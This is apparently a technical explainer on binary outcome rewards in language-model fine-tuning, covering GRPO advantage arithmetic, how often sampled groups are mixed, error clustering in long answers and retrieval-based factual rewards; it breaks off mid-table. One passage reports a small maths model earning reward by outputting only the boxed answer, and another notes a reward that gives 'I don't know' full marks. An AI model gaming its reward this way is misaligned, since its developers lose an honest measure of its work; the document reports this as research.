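# All-or-nothing rewards in language-model fine-tuning: one wrong fact or failed test scores zero, and whether sampled groups still teach

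## Background: one score for a whole response, and learning from a group of samples

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its initial training on a large body of text. In one common form, the developer has the model answer the same prompt several times, scores each answer, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. An all-or-nothing reward, which papers often call a binary outcome reward, gives 1 to a response that is right in every checked part and 0 to any other, so a long answer with one wrong fact gets the same score as complete nonsense.

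Suppose the prompt asks for a short account of Ryan Coogler's win at the 98th Academy Awards. Coogler won his first Oscar, for the original screenplay of *Sinners*, at the ceremony on Sunday, March 15, 2026. Both facts appear among the examples in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's search summaries. The model writes eight answers. Two are correct in every detail and score 1, while the other six contain at least one error each and score 0. One of those six has the right person, prize and film but puts the ceremony on March 16. Another says Coogler won Best Actor in 2019, and it gets the same score.

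The verifier is the program or model that checks a response and scores it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built one for factual writing. They collect web pages on each prompt in advance, pick out the passages closest to the response, and have a second language model check the response against those passages for contradictions. One clear contradiction makes the score 0, and the verifier's instructions list wrong dates among the errors. Omissions don't count as errors, so an answer about Coogler that never mentions the date can still score 1.

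For code, the verifier usually runs tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a program's pass rate as the fraction of tests it passes. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A developer can also use the pass rate itself as the reward. This is a form of partial credit, which gives a partly right response a score between 0 and 1. In prose, the natural part to score is the claim, a single checkable factual statement extracted from the response. A per-claim reward uses a separate verdict on each claim, either averaging the verdicts into one score or applying each verdict to the text of its claim.

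A group is the set of responses that the current model writes for one prompt, and G is the number of responses in it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, say that G is usually 8 or 16, chosen more by convention than by calculation. A mixed group contains at least one response scored 1 and at least one scored 0. In a uniform group, every response has the same score, so there is nothing to compare. (Bay and Yearick call such groups silent; other terms are "degenerate" and "zero-variance".) How likely a group is to be mixed or uniform depends on the success probability p, the chance that a response sampled from the current model for a given prompt scores 1. Each prompt has its own p, which changes as the model trains.

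### Raising better responses relative to worse ones

The methods discussed here are forms of preference-based fine-tuning, meaning any training that makes better responses more likely relative to worse ones. The preferences first came from people. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the then-standard recipe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Human labelers pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model moves away from the one it started from, limits this movement. Without it, the model can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. A verifier that marks answers right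 or wrong can take the labelers' place, since a right answer can be treated as preferred to a wrong one.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The eight Coogler answers supply up to twelve pairs, since either of the two right answers can go with any of the six wrong ones, but there would be no pairs if all eight were wrong.

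*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues on mathematical reasoning in open models, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources than proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict each response's score, and it credits a response for scoring above the prediction. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average score, so it doesn't need the second network. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that many variants of GRPO have followed.

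The quantity that GRPO computes for each response is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the score of response i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are taken over all G scores in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of responses with a negative one. The effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

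For the Coogler group the mean is 2/8, or 0.25. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two large pushes up and the six smaller pushes down add to zero, as they always do. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.) Other counts of right answers give other splits:

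| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success gets a very large advantage, but that doesn't make its group the most influential one. Every response has a direction in which a change to the model's parameters would make that response more likely. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong scores, the GRPO update from one group is the average direction of the right responses minus the average direction of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. The last column of the table is therefore the multiplier on the contrast between right and wrong. It peaks when the group splits evenly and vanishes when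 the group is uniform. (The result is exact for an update computed on fresh samples, with the KL penalty and GRPO's limits on step size set aside.)

When none or all of the eight responses succeed, every score equals the mean and the formula gives 0/0. Li and colleagues, like many others, add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0 for every response. The scores then make no response more or less likely. If the objective includes a KL penalty, as in *DeepSeekMath*, that term can still pull the model back toward its starting point.

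GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, in a response. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that it therefore reinforces or suppresses whole responses and cannot single out the tokens responsible for the outcome. In the answer with the wrong date, Coogler's name and the film's title get the same −0.58 as "March 16". The difference emerges only over many groups, because the correct name appears in both rewarded and unrewarded responses, while the wrong date appears only in unrewarded ones.

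### How strictness makes success rare

An answer with many parts has many chances to score 0. If a response makes n claims, and each is right with probability q independently of the rest, then the whole response is right with probability

p = q^n

If a response makes twenty claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the whole response is right only 36% of the time. At 90% per claim, this falls to 12%, and at 80%, to 1.2%.

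The chance of a mixed group follows from p. All G responses score 1 with probability p^G, and all of them score 0 with probability (1 − p)^G. Those are the only two ways for a group to be uniform, and they can't both happen, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This formula assumes that the G responses are independent of one another, which is safe: the model generates each one separately from the same prompt. It is also a close relative of pass@k, a common measure of a model's reach, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is fully correct. For a prompt with a known p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of a mixed group is pass@G minus the chance that all G succeed. (When p is only an estimate, putting it into that expression gives values that are too low on average. Li and colleagues instead sample n programs, count the c that are fully correct, and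 compute the chance that a random k of the n include at least one of the c.)

For answers of twenty independent claims, the formula gives:

| Chance that each claim is right (q) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 65% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 9% | 17% | 52% |

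The drop is abrupt. A model that gets 95% of its claims right provides a comparison on nearly every prompt, and a model that gets 80% right wastes nine groups out of ten. The break-even point, where half of all groups of eight are mixed, lies at a q of about 0.88. Sampling more helps, but at a price. When p is tiny the chance of a mixed group is roughly G times p, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the chance and also doubles the bill. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question, which in the bottom row would still leave almost half the groups uniform. (Its scores came from a learned reward model and not from a right-or-wrong check, so its own groups didn't face this problem in the same form.)

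Longer answers lower p, just as a lower q does. If q stays at 0.95 but the answer has 60 claims, p falls to 4.6% and the share of mixed groups of eight falls to 31%. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on financial requests, shows this pattern in real output. It sorts responses from the model Kimi K3 into four bands by number of claims. From the lowest band to the highest, the share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim rises from 43% to 81%, while the share of claims that are unconfirmed stays between 3.6% and 4.6%. According to the benchmark's analysis, length may not be the cause. Still, when the error rate per claim is nearly constant, an answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error, so a strict score would penalize longer answers more often.

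The value of q also depends on what the verifier counts as an error. Chen and colleagues' evaluation counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved text supported it. By that rule, Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, wrote biographies with an average of 30 claims before training, of which 8.8 were correct. With those numbers, q^n is so small that a fully correct biography is practically impossible. The training reward was more lenient, because it was 0 only if the retrieved text contradicted something. A claim that the text doesn't address fails the evaluation but passes the reward, so a model that looks hopeless under the evaluation's rule can still look trainable under the reward's.

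### When errors come together

The q^n calculation assumes that the parts of a response succeed or fail independently. They often don't, and the prediction can then be very far off.

Suppose a programming problem has 20 tests, and the model writes a fully correct program with probability 0.3 and otherwise a flawed one that passes each test independently with probability 0.7. The average pass rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. A flawed program almost never passes all 20 tests (0.7^20 is less than one in a thousand), so about 30% of programs pass everything, and 94% of groups of eight are mixed, meaning they contain both programs that pass everything and programs that don't. Someone who knew only the 79% average and treated the tests as independent would expect just 0.79^20, or 0.9%, of programs to pass everything and 7% of groups to be mixed. They would probably give up on the all-or-nothing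 reward, even though it gives a learning signal in almost every group.

The made-up numbers exaggerate, but tests on the same program do tend to pass or fail together, because they all exercise the same algorithm. A program that crashes on loading fails every test. Li and colleagues looked at the pass rates of programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote during training, keeping only the groups in which scores differed. Only 47.2% of the programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The rest passed every test or none, which would be unlikely if a middling program passed or failed each test independently. Li and colleagues cite the 47.2% to show that many programs have intermediate pass rates, and it supports that too.

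Long factual documents show the same clumping, though to very different degrees. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from company filings and checked 77,272 claims against those same filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims from any agent, yet between 37% and 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Luo and colleagues write down the independence formula but decline to predict with it, on the ground that errors may cluster. Doing the sum anyway shows how much they cluster:

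| Agent | Claims per memo | Contradicted claims | Error-free memos if errors were independent | Error-free memos observed | Contradicted claims per faulty memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 32% | 63% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 53% | 59% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 57% | 60% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 53% | 59% | 1.54 |

Codex has the highest error rate per claim and the most claims per memo, and it still produces the largest share of clean memos. Its errors pile up in fewer documents. Part of the reason is visible in the kind of mistake it makes: 132 of its 402 contradicted claims say that a company did not disclose some figure that the filings in fact contain. In a memo on Home Depot, Codex reports comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three separate sections, although the earnings release gives an increase of 0.8%. That is one oversight,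 three wrong claims and one spoiled memo. DeepSeek's errors, by contrast, fall almost as independence predicts. A per-claim error rate alone would rank these agents the wrong way round for an all-or-nothing score. (A human check upheld 94% of the contradictions it sampled, so some of the faulty memos are probably clean, but not enough to close a gap like the one for Codex.)

Each of these memos covers a different company and quarter, so the errors may have arisen in either of two ways. The agent may write a clean memo on some attempts at a filing and a bad one on others. Or it may succeed every time on easy filings and fail every time on others. Both patterns produce the same table, but the difference matters for training because eight memos on the same filing would form a mixed group only in the first case.

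In the programming example, suppose the overall full-pass rate of 30% comes from equal numbers of two kinds of problem, one that the model solves 60% of the time and one that it never solves. The solvable problems give mixed groups 98% of the time and the others never do, so 49% of all groups are mixed, compared with 94% if every problem had a p of 0.3. Spreading p out around a fixed average can only reduce the share of mixed groups, because the curve 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G bends downward everywhere.

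Published benchmark scores mostly don't separate the two explanations. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 89% of claims agree with the cited sources and a summary has about 13 claims. If claims were independent, 22% of summaries would be fully consistent, but 42% are. Some of that gap arises because summaries vary in length and short ones are far more often fully consistent. *ReCUBE* (2026), a coding benchmark, removes a file from a software project, has a model write it again, and runs about 29 tests on the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 passes 60.4% of the tests on average and all of them on 37.6% of the files. If tests passed independently at that average rate, fewer than one file in a million would pass them all. The excess could come from correlated tests within a file, from some files being easier than others, or, most likely, from both. *AgenticFinBench* gives more reason to suspect differences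 between questions, because in each of its 18 configurations the worst-affected tenth of questions contains between 38% and 93% of all unconfirmed claims.

Even a precise average over many prompts therefore can't be used to determine how often a group will contain both passing and failing responses. Measuring that requires giving the same model the same prompt many times and counting how many responses pass.

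## Maths answers marked right or wrong: how often a group is mixed

A maths problem with a single final answer is the simplest case for an all-or-nothing reward, because only one part has to be right. The verifier extracts the answer from the response, ignores the working, and returns 1 if the answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. Researchers have run models dozens of times on each problem, which is necessary to measure how often a group is mixed.

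### The size of one group's update

Bay and Yearick showed that the standard deviation of a group's scores multiplies its GRPO update, and the proof takes only a few lines. If k of the G responses are right, the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The average gradient is s₊ for the right responses and s₋ for the wrong ones.

The advantage formula gives each right response (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong response −k/(Gσ). GRPO multiplies every gradient by its advantage and averages over the group. The right gradients add up to k·s₊ and the wrong ones to (G − k)·s₋, so

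update = (1/G) × [ (G − k)/(Gσ) × k·s₊ − k/(Gσ) × (G − k)·s₋ ] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s₊ − s₋)

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², one σ cancels:

update = σ(s₊ − s₋) = √(k(G − k))/G × (s₊ − s₋)

For a group of eight, the multiplier is √7/8 (about 0.33) with one right answer, 0.5 with four and 0 with eight. (The proof requires a mixed group because it divides by σ.) A single right answer therefore moves the model about two thirds as far as an even split would, if the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally large.

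That contrast may not be worth following. At k = 1 only one response is right, and it may be right by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, earned its reward by writing only the boxed answer, 40. Training on that problem alone shortened the average response from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from 65% to 48%. Training on one problem is an extreme set-up, but under the identity this group would get the same multiplier as one with a properly reasoned solution.

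Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by σ, so the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. A group with one success in eight then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight than Dr. GRPO on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

### 215,608 problems with 64 attempts each

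Big-Math is a collection of competition and textbook problems. For 215,608 of them there is a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, succeeded in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick treated each recorded success rate as the problem's p and calculated how often a group would be uniform:

| Group size G | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
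| Mixed groups | 41% | 56% | 68% | 77% | 83% |
| Mixed groups per 1,000 samples | 103 | 70 | 43 | 24 | 13 |

The last row is calculated from the row above it but moves in the opposite direction as group size increases. A larger share of bigger groups is mixed, but a fixed number of samples covers far fewer problems. With 1,000 samples on Big-Math, a developer gets five times as many mixed groups at G = 8 as at G = 64, although the contrast within each small group is noisier because it rests on fewer responses.

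Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2%. Bay and Yearick call this 11.2% irreducible, because a problem whose solve rate p is exactly 0 or 1 gives a uniform group at every size. That is true of the recorded rates, but failing 64 times doesn't prove that p is 0, since a problem with a p of 1% has a 53% chance of the same record.

The formula also overstates the waste a little, because success rates estimated from 64 attempts are more spread out than the true ones. Bay and Yearick checked this by drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded marks, and found that 43% were uniform at G = 8 and 30% at G = 16. The gap is wider at G = 64, where all 64 attempts form the group. They were uniform on 11.2% of problems, compared with the formula's 17%.

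All of this describes one model at one moment, but training changes the success rates. Bay and Yearick simulated a training run of 150 steps with groups of eight, using a simplified setup without a language model. Each of 6,000 problems had a single adjustable number that set its p, with starting values drawn from the Big-Math record. The share of uniform groups followed the formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.999), which is nearly guaranteed when the simulation draws each mark independently from a known p. The more informative result is that the share rose toward 100% as p approached 1 on more and more problems. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so progress on some can help or hurt others, which the simulation leaves out.

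### How large a group should be

The same identity leads to a rule for choosing the group size, G. In very large groups, the share of right answers is almost exactly p and the multiplier is √(p(1 − p)). Smaller groups have a lower average multiplier, partly because some are all right or all wrong, and partly because a more uneven split lowers σ by more than a more even one raises it. A group of eight averages 93% of the large-group multiplier at p = 0.5 and 54% at p = 0.05.

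Bay and Yearick approximate the shortfall as 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). To keep it below a fraction ε, the group needs

G ≥ 1/(8εp(1 − p))

They also calculated the exact sizes. The rule's answer is in parentheses:

| Success probability p | G for 90% of the large-group update | G for 95% | G for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
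| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The rule underestimates how many samples are needed when p is near 0 or 1, where developers would most want guidance. It approximates a smooth curve around p, and near those extremes the approximation misses much of the loss from uniform groups. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the rule gives 26 samples to reach 90%, but the true number is 42. At p = 0.001, it gives about 2,500 samples to reach 95%, which is impractical and still too low. It gives no number at p = 0. The rule also doesn't show whether the samples would do more good on another problem.

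A coarser guide is the value of p below which most groups are uniform. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) puts it at 15.9% for groups of 4, 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, so larger groups make most groups mixed for a model slightly below it, but not for one far below.

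### The first steps of real training

Whether a run starts above that threshold can depend on the prompt. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the prompt described the required layout but gave no examples, the model followed the layout 62.6% of the time and got the answer right 0.08% of the time. Many of the well-formatted responses just repeated the question or trailed off into fragments of web code. Adding three worked examples to the same prompt format raised the share of correct answers to 18.3%.

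For groups of eight, a p of 0.08% means that 99.4% of groups are all wrong. Hou's planned run of 200 steps would have produced 6,400 groups, about 40 of them mixed. At the 18.3% reached with the three examples, the formula gives 80% mixed groups. The examples made the run workable without any change to the model, the problems or the reward. By comparison, four ways of normalizing the update, including Dr. GRPO, ended within four percentage points of one another.

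Both of those shares come from putting an average success rate into the formula, as if every question had the same p. Each step of the three-example run used 32 groups of eight responses, and Hou's software dropped the uniform groups. In the logs, 184 of the 256 responses survived at the start of one run, and 112 survived at the start of another that differed only in its random seed. That is 23 and 14 mixed groups out of 32, or 72% and 44%, where the formula predicts about 26. Two batches are a small sample, but 14 is too far below 26 to be chance if all questions were equally hard. Questions of varying difficulty would produce such a shortfall.

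Hou also tried training with the bare question as the prompt, where the success rate was 0.23%, so a step of 256 responses contained 0.6 right answers on average. After 80 steps, one run had reached 8.9% accuracy and the other 1.3%. Training can still make progress when successes are this rare, but the result depends heavily on which few responses happen to be right.

A model can also start above the threshold and fall below it. Aphale and Liu report a case from programming, where the reward depends on passing every unit test. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 problems, for between one and 5.8 passes over the data, and then ran GRPO with groups of eight. Before GRPO, the longest-trained version solved the most test problems per attempt, 18.7% against 15.1% for the shortest-trained. It ended up worst, with a pass@10 that peaked at 48% during GRPO, while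 the shortest-trained version reached 81%.

In one run of the longest-trained version, the success rate per attempt fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, the formula gives 85% uniform groups, compared with about 19% before GRPO began. Aphale and Liu describe the model at that point as effectively frozen. However, the 85% is calculated from the average on 40 test problems, and the training problems were a different set, selected so that another version of the model solved them sometimes but not always. Uniform groups can't explain the fall, since their scores don't push the model in any direction, but they can explain why the model struggled to recover. It did recover somewhat, with pass@10 rising from 18% at step 200 to 33% at step 400, so training was still providing some signal.

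*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) logged how often groups were mixed over 16,882 steps of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight. The scores had no spread in 53.6% of early steps. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over the whole run for two models trained on 17,398 competition problems with whole-number answers. Its runs on logic puzzles had fewer mixed groups, 37% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger.

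*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, contains the most lopsided log. A 32-billion-parameter model was learning to solve hard competition maths problems, with eight attempts at each. In about 70% of steps, every attempt at every problem failed, and the reward and loss were both exactly zero. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning from them. This split suggests that the problems varied widely in difficulty.

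| Run | Data | Group size | Stage | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou, OLMo-2 1B, first seed | GSM8K | 8 | First step; last of 200 | 72%; 56% |
| Hou, OLMo-2 1B, second seed | GSM8K | 8 | First step; last of 200 | 44%; 66% |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH | 8 | Early; middle; late | 46%; 39%; 38% |
| Ellison and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Competition maths | 8 | Whole run | 46% |
| Ellison and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Competition maths | 8 | Whole run | 53% |
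| Verma, 32B model | Hard competition maths | 8 | Whole run | Present in about 30% of steps |

Roughly half the groups in an ordinary maths run are therefore wasted, close to the 44% that Big-Math suggests for the same group size. The models and problem sets differ too much for this agreement to mean much. Developers tend to choose problems that suit their model, which alone would keep the share from being very high or very low.

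### From all wrong to all right

Consider a single problem that the model gradually learns to solve, sampled in groups of eight:

| Success probability p | All wrong | Mixed | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 57% | under 1% |
| 0.50 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |
| 0.90 | under 1% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.98 | under 1% | 15% | 85% |

On hard data, most problems begin near the top of this table, so most uniform groups early in training contain only wrong answers. As training succeeds, problems move down the table, and most uniform groups later in training contain only right answers. The share of mixed groups can therefore rise and then fall within one run. If the data is easy for the model from the start, the share only falls.

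In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths, and the share of problems with only correct answers kept growing during training. In the MATH run from *EP-GRPO*, the share of steps with no spread in rewards rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% midway and 61.8% late. Yu and colleagues conclude that the lack of spread doesn't go away with training. However, the rise may well come from the model getting more answers right, since the published shares don't separate all-wrong groups from all-right ones.

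Another of Verma's runs can be used to estimate how quickly the signal shrinks as a model improves. Qwen3-4B went from 81.7% to 94.6% on the GSM8K test within 100 steps. If its sampled answers to the training questions were right as often as its test answers, and all questions were equally hard, the share of groups of eight with every answer right would have risen from 20% to 64%. Any spread in difficulty would raise both figures. Over the next 150 steps the test score gained only 0.2 points, and Verma concluded that the run should have stopped earlier.

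*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) tracked how often groups were mixed when researchers trained models on either the easiest or the hardest problems available. The models soon learned to solve the easy problems, which then stopped contributing to training. The hard problems, which the models could still sometimes solve, kept producing mixed groups, and models trained on them often improved by over 30 percentage points more than those trained on the easy ones.

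Not every problem that starts out all wrong improves with training, though. Ellison and colleagues used a short trial run to predict which problems would start producing successes, then tracked them through the main run. The chance of an all-wrong group fell steadily in the quarter of problems predicted most likely to do so, but hardly changed in the quarter predicted least likely. So two problems that look equally hopeless at the start can end up very differently. A moderately easy problem can become less likely to give a mixed group as the model improves. If its p rises from 0.55 to 0.92, the chance of a mixed group of eight drops from 99% to 49%.

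### What the KL penalty does with a uniform group

When every answer in a group gets the same mark, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that can still change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* isolated this effect by training only on 190 MATH problems, each of which gave the same result on all 512 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, so the model stayed near its starting point and learned nothing new.

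At the first step the model is identical to the one it started from, so the penalty has no effect and an all-wrong group leaves the model unchanged. Late in training the model has moved away from that starting point, often for good reasons, and the penalty on an all-right group pulls it back toward a version that was worse at the problem. This pull is usually weak (Ellison and colleagues weighted the penalty at 0.001), and mixed groups in the same batch can outweigh it.

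The penalty can also mislead anyone watching the run, because it keeps the loss changing even when no group provides a learning signal. Verma therefore recommends logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups separately. Many all-wrong groups mean the problems are too hard and many all-right groups mean they are too easy, a distinction the average reward doesn't show.

The penalty also did not repair a run that had lost its training signal. When Aphale and Liu added one to their longest-trained model, with a weight of 0.01 (the only weight they tried), the model's best pass@10 fell from 53% to 46%.

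### Replacing uniform groups

*DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Without the penalty, groups whose responses are all right or all wrong contribute nothing, and the method's dynamic sampling replaces them. It samples 16 responses to each problem in a batch, discards the uniform groups, and draws more problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. It then updates the model.

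Discarding uniform groups, which contribute zero gradient, changes little by itself. If four groups in ten are uniform, the batch's average gradient is 40% smaller than it would be with only mixed groups, but Hou points out that Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels an overall change of scale. Replacing the uniform groups with mixed ones helps because the update then averages over more mixed groups and is less noisy, much as it would be with a larger batch.

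Those replacements require extra samples. If a share m of groups is mixed, the system draws an average of 1/m groups for every one it keeps. That is 1.8 groups with the Big-Math figures at G = 8, and it would be 2.6 late in the MATH run from *EP-GRPO*. It was 3.5 in the simulation by Bay and Yearick, mostly because of problems at the two extremes. It would have been about 157 with Hou's first prompt format.

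*DAPO* nevertheless reports that the extra sampling had little effect on total training time. When all responses in a batch have to finish before the update, the few longest ones determine the waiting time, and extra shorter ones can be generated while those finish. The model also needed fewer updates to reach the same score. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the sequence. The runs compared drew different numbers of samples, so some of that gain may come from extra sampling of any kind.

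Ellison and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Over six maths benchmarks, resampling raised average accuracy from 37.7% to 38.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 48.1% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B. Their version resamples answers to the same problem until both right and wrong ones appear or it reaches a limit, whereas *DAPO* moves on to other problems. Resampling the same problem barely changed the share of mixed groups among all those generated, which went from 45.8% to 47.1% for the smaller model. The result is therefore weak evidence against *DAPO*, but it shows that repeatedly sampling a problem whose answers are all right or all wrong helps little.

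*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong tilts training toward problems of middling difficulty, because with a fixed group size the system discards hard problems nearly every time. With 16 responses per problem, the system almost always keeps a problem that the model solves half the time, but keeps one that it solves 1% of the time in only 15% of draws, even though the model may have more to learn from the harder problem.

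Resampling can only find correct answers that the model sometimes produces, so neither version helps when the chance of a correct answer, p, is 0. Every group is then all wrong, whatever its size G. A system that redraws the same problem continues until it hits its limit, and one that moves on discards the problem every time it comes up.

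## Long answers marked zero for one factual error

An all-or-nothing reward can fail on text with many claims because almost no answers earn it. A biography can make thirty claims, all of which must be right, whereas a maths answer has one part to get right. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward based on a checklist of criteria gave more than zero to only 21 of 6,000 medical answers, though some of the others scored around 0.9 on the checklist. The answers came in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups can have contained both passing and failing answers.

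Chen and colleagues nevertheless got a strict reward to work on long factual answers. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), avoids the problem mainly by using a lenient definition of an error.

### From a user's question to a score

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers use GPT-4.1 to select prompts that call for checkable facts. Before training, they run a Google search for each selected prompt and store up to ten web pages. They drop any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages.

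During training, the system splits the stored pages into 512-token passages and uses BM25, a standard keyword method, to find the eight that best match. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against these eight passages at once for contradictions. Paraphrases, reasonable inferences and background that the passages don't mention all pass.

GRPO compares eight responses to each prompt. A training step uses 16 prompts, so it needs 128 checks, and a typical run lasts 2,000 steps. Checking each response with a single call to the verifier keeps the amount of computation manageable. Checking claim by claim takes one call to extract the claims and one more to check each claim, or 31 calls for a biography with 30 claims.

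One published example is a question about US states named after royalty. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave false information about Connecticut and Rhode Island. After training, it left out those errors and added relevant examples.

### Why the reward is not always 0

The untrained Qwen3-8B got only 8.8 of the 30 claims in its average biography right. Each of the other 21 does not necessarily reduce the score to zero, because the reward ignores claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The verifier checks claims against about 4,000 tokens of web text, which will not address many invented details about a little-known person.

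How much this helps depends on how many claims the passages contradict. For a 30-claim answer with independent errors:

| Share of claims contradicted | Chance that the answer scores 1 | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 99% |
| 5% | 21% | 86% |
| 10% | 4% | 29% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1% |

A model could therefore still produce mixed groups most of the time even if 70% of its claims were unsupported, as long as evidence contradicted few of those claims.

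The training prompts, which are ordinary users' questions, are also easier than biographies. The model's error rate depends heavily on the subject. In biographies, 76% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 48% on WildHallucinations, a benchmark about people, places and other things that users ask about.

Nearly every question has a possible response that scores 1, because the reward doesn't penalise omissions and gives "I don't know" full marks. The model can therefore earn the reward on a hard question by claiming less, whereas sampling can't help with a maths problem that the model never solves.

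Chen and colleagues don't report the share of mixed groups in their published results or training details. The closest evidence is that they didn't run DPO on the binary scores because collecting pairs would be inefficient, which suggests that for many prompts, every response got the same score.

### Results against other ways of training

The comparison covers two sizes of Qwen3 and four other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO used a fixed set of responses chosen for high VeriScore, the share of claims that evidence supports. The other two methods were reinforcement learning, one with a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward and one with VeriScore.

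In the table, long-form error is the average share of unsupported claims on biographies and WildHallucinations. Short-answer error is the share of questions answered wrongly on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having a judge model compare answers with a reference model's, and higher scores are better.

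| Training | 8B: long-form error | 8B: short-answer error | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: long-form error | 4B: short-answer error | 4B: AlpacaEval |
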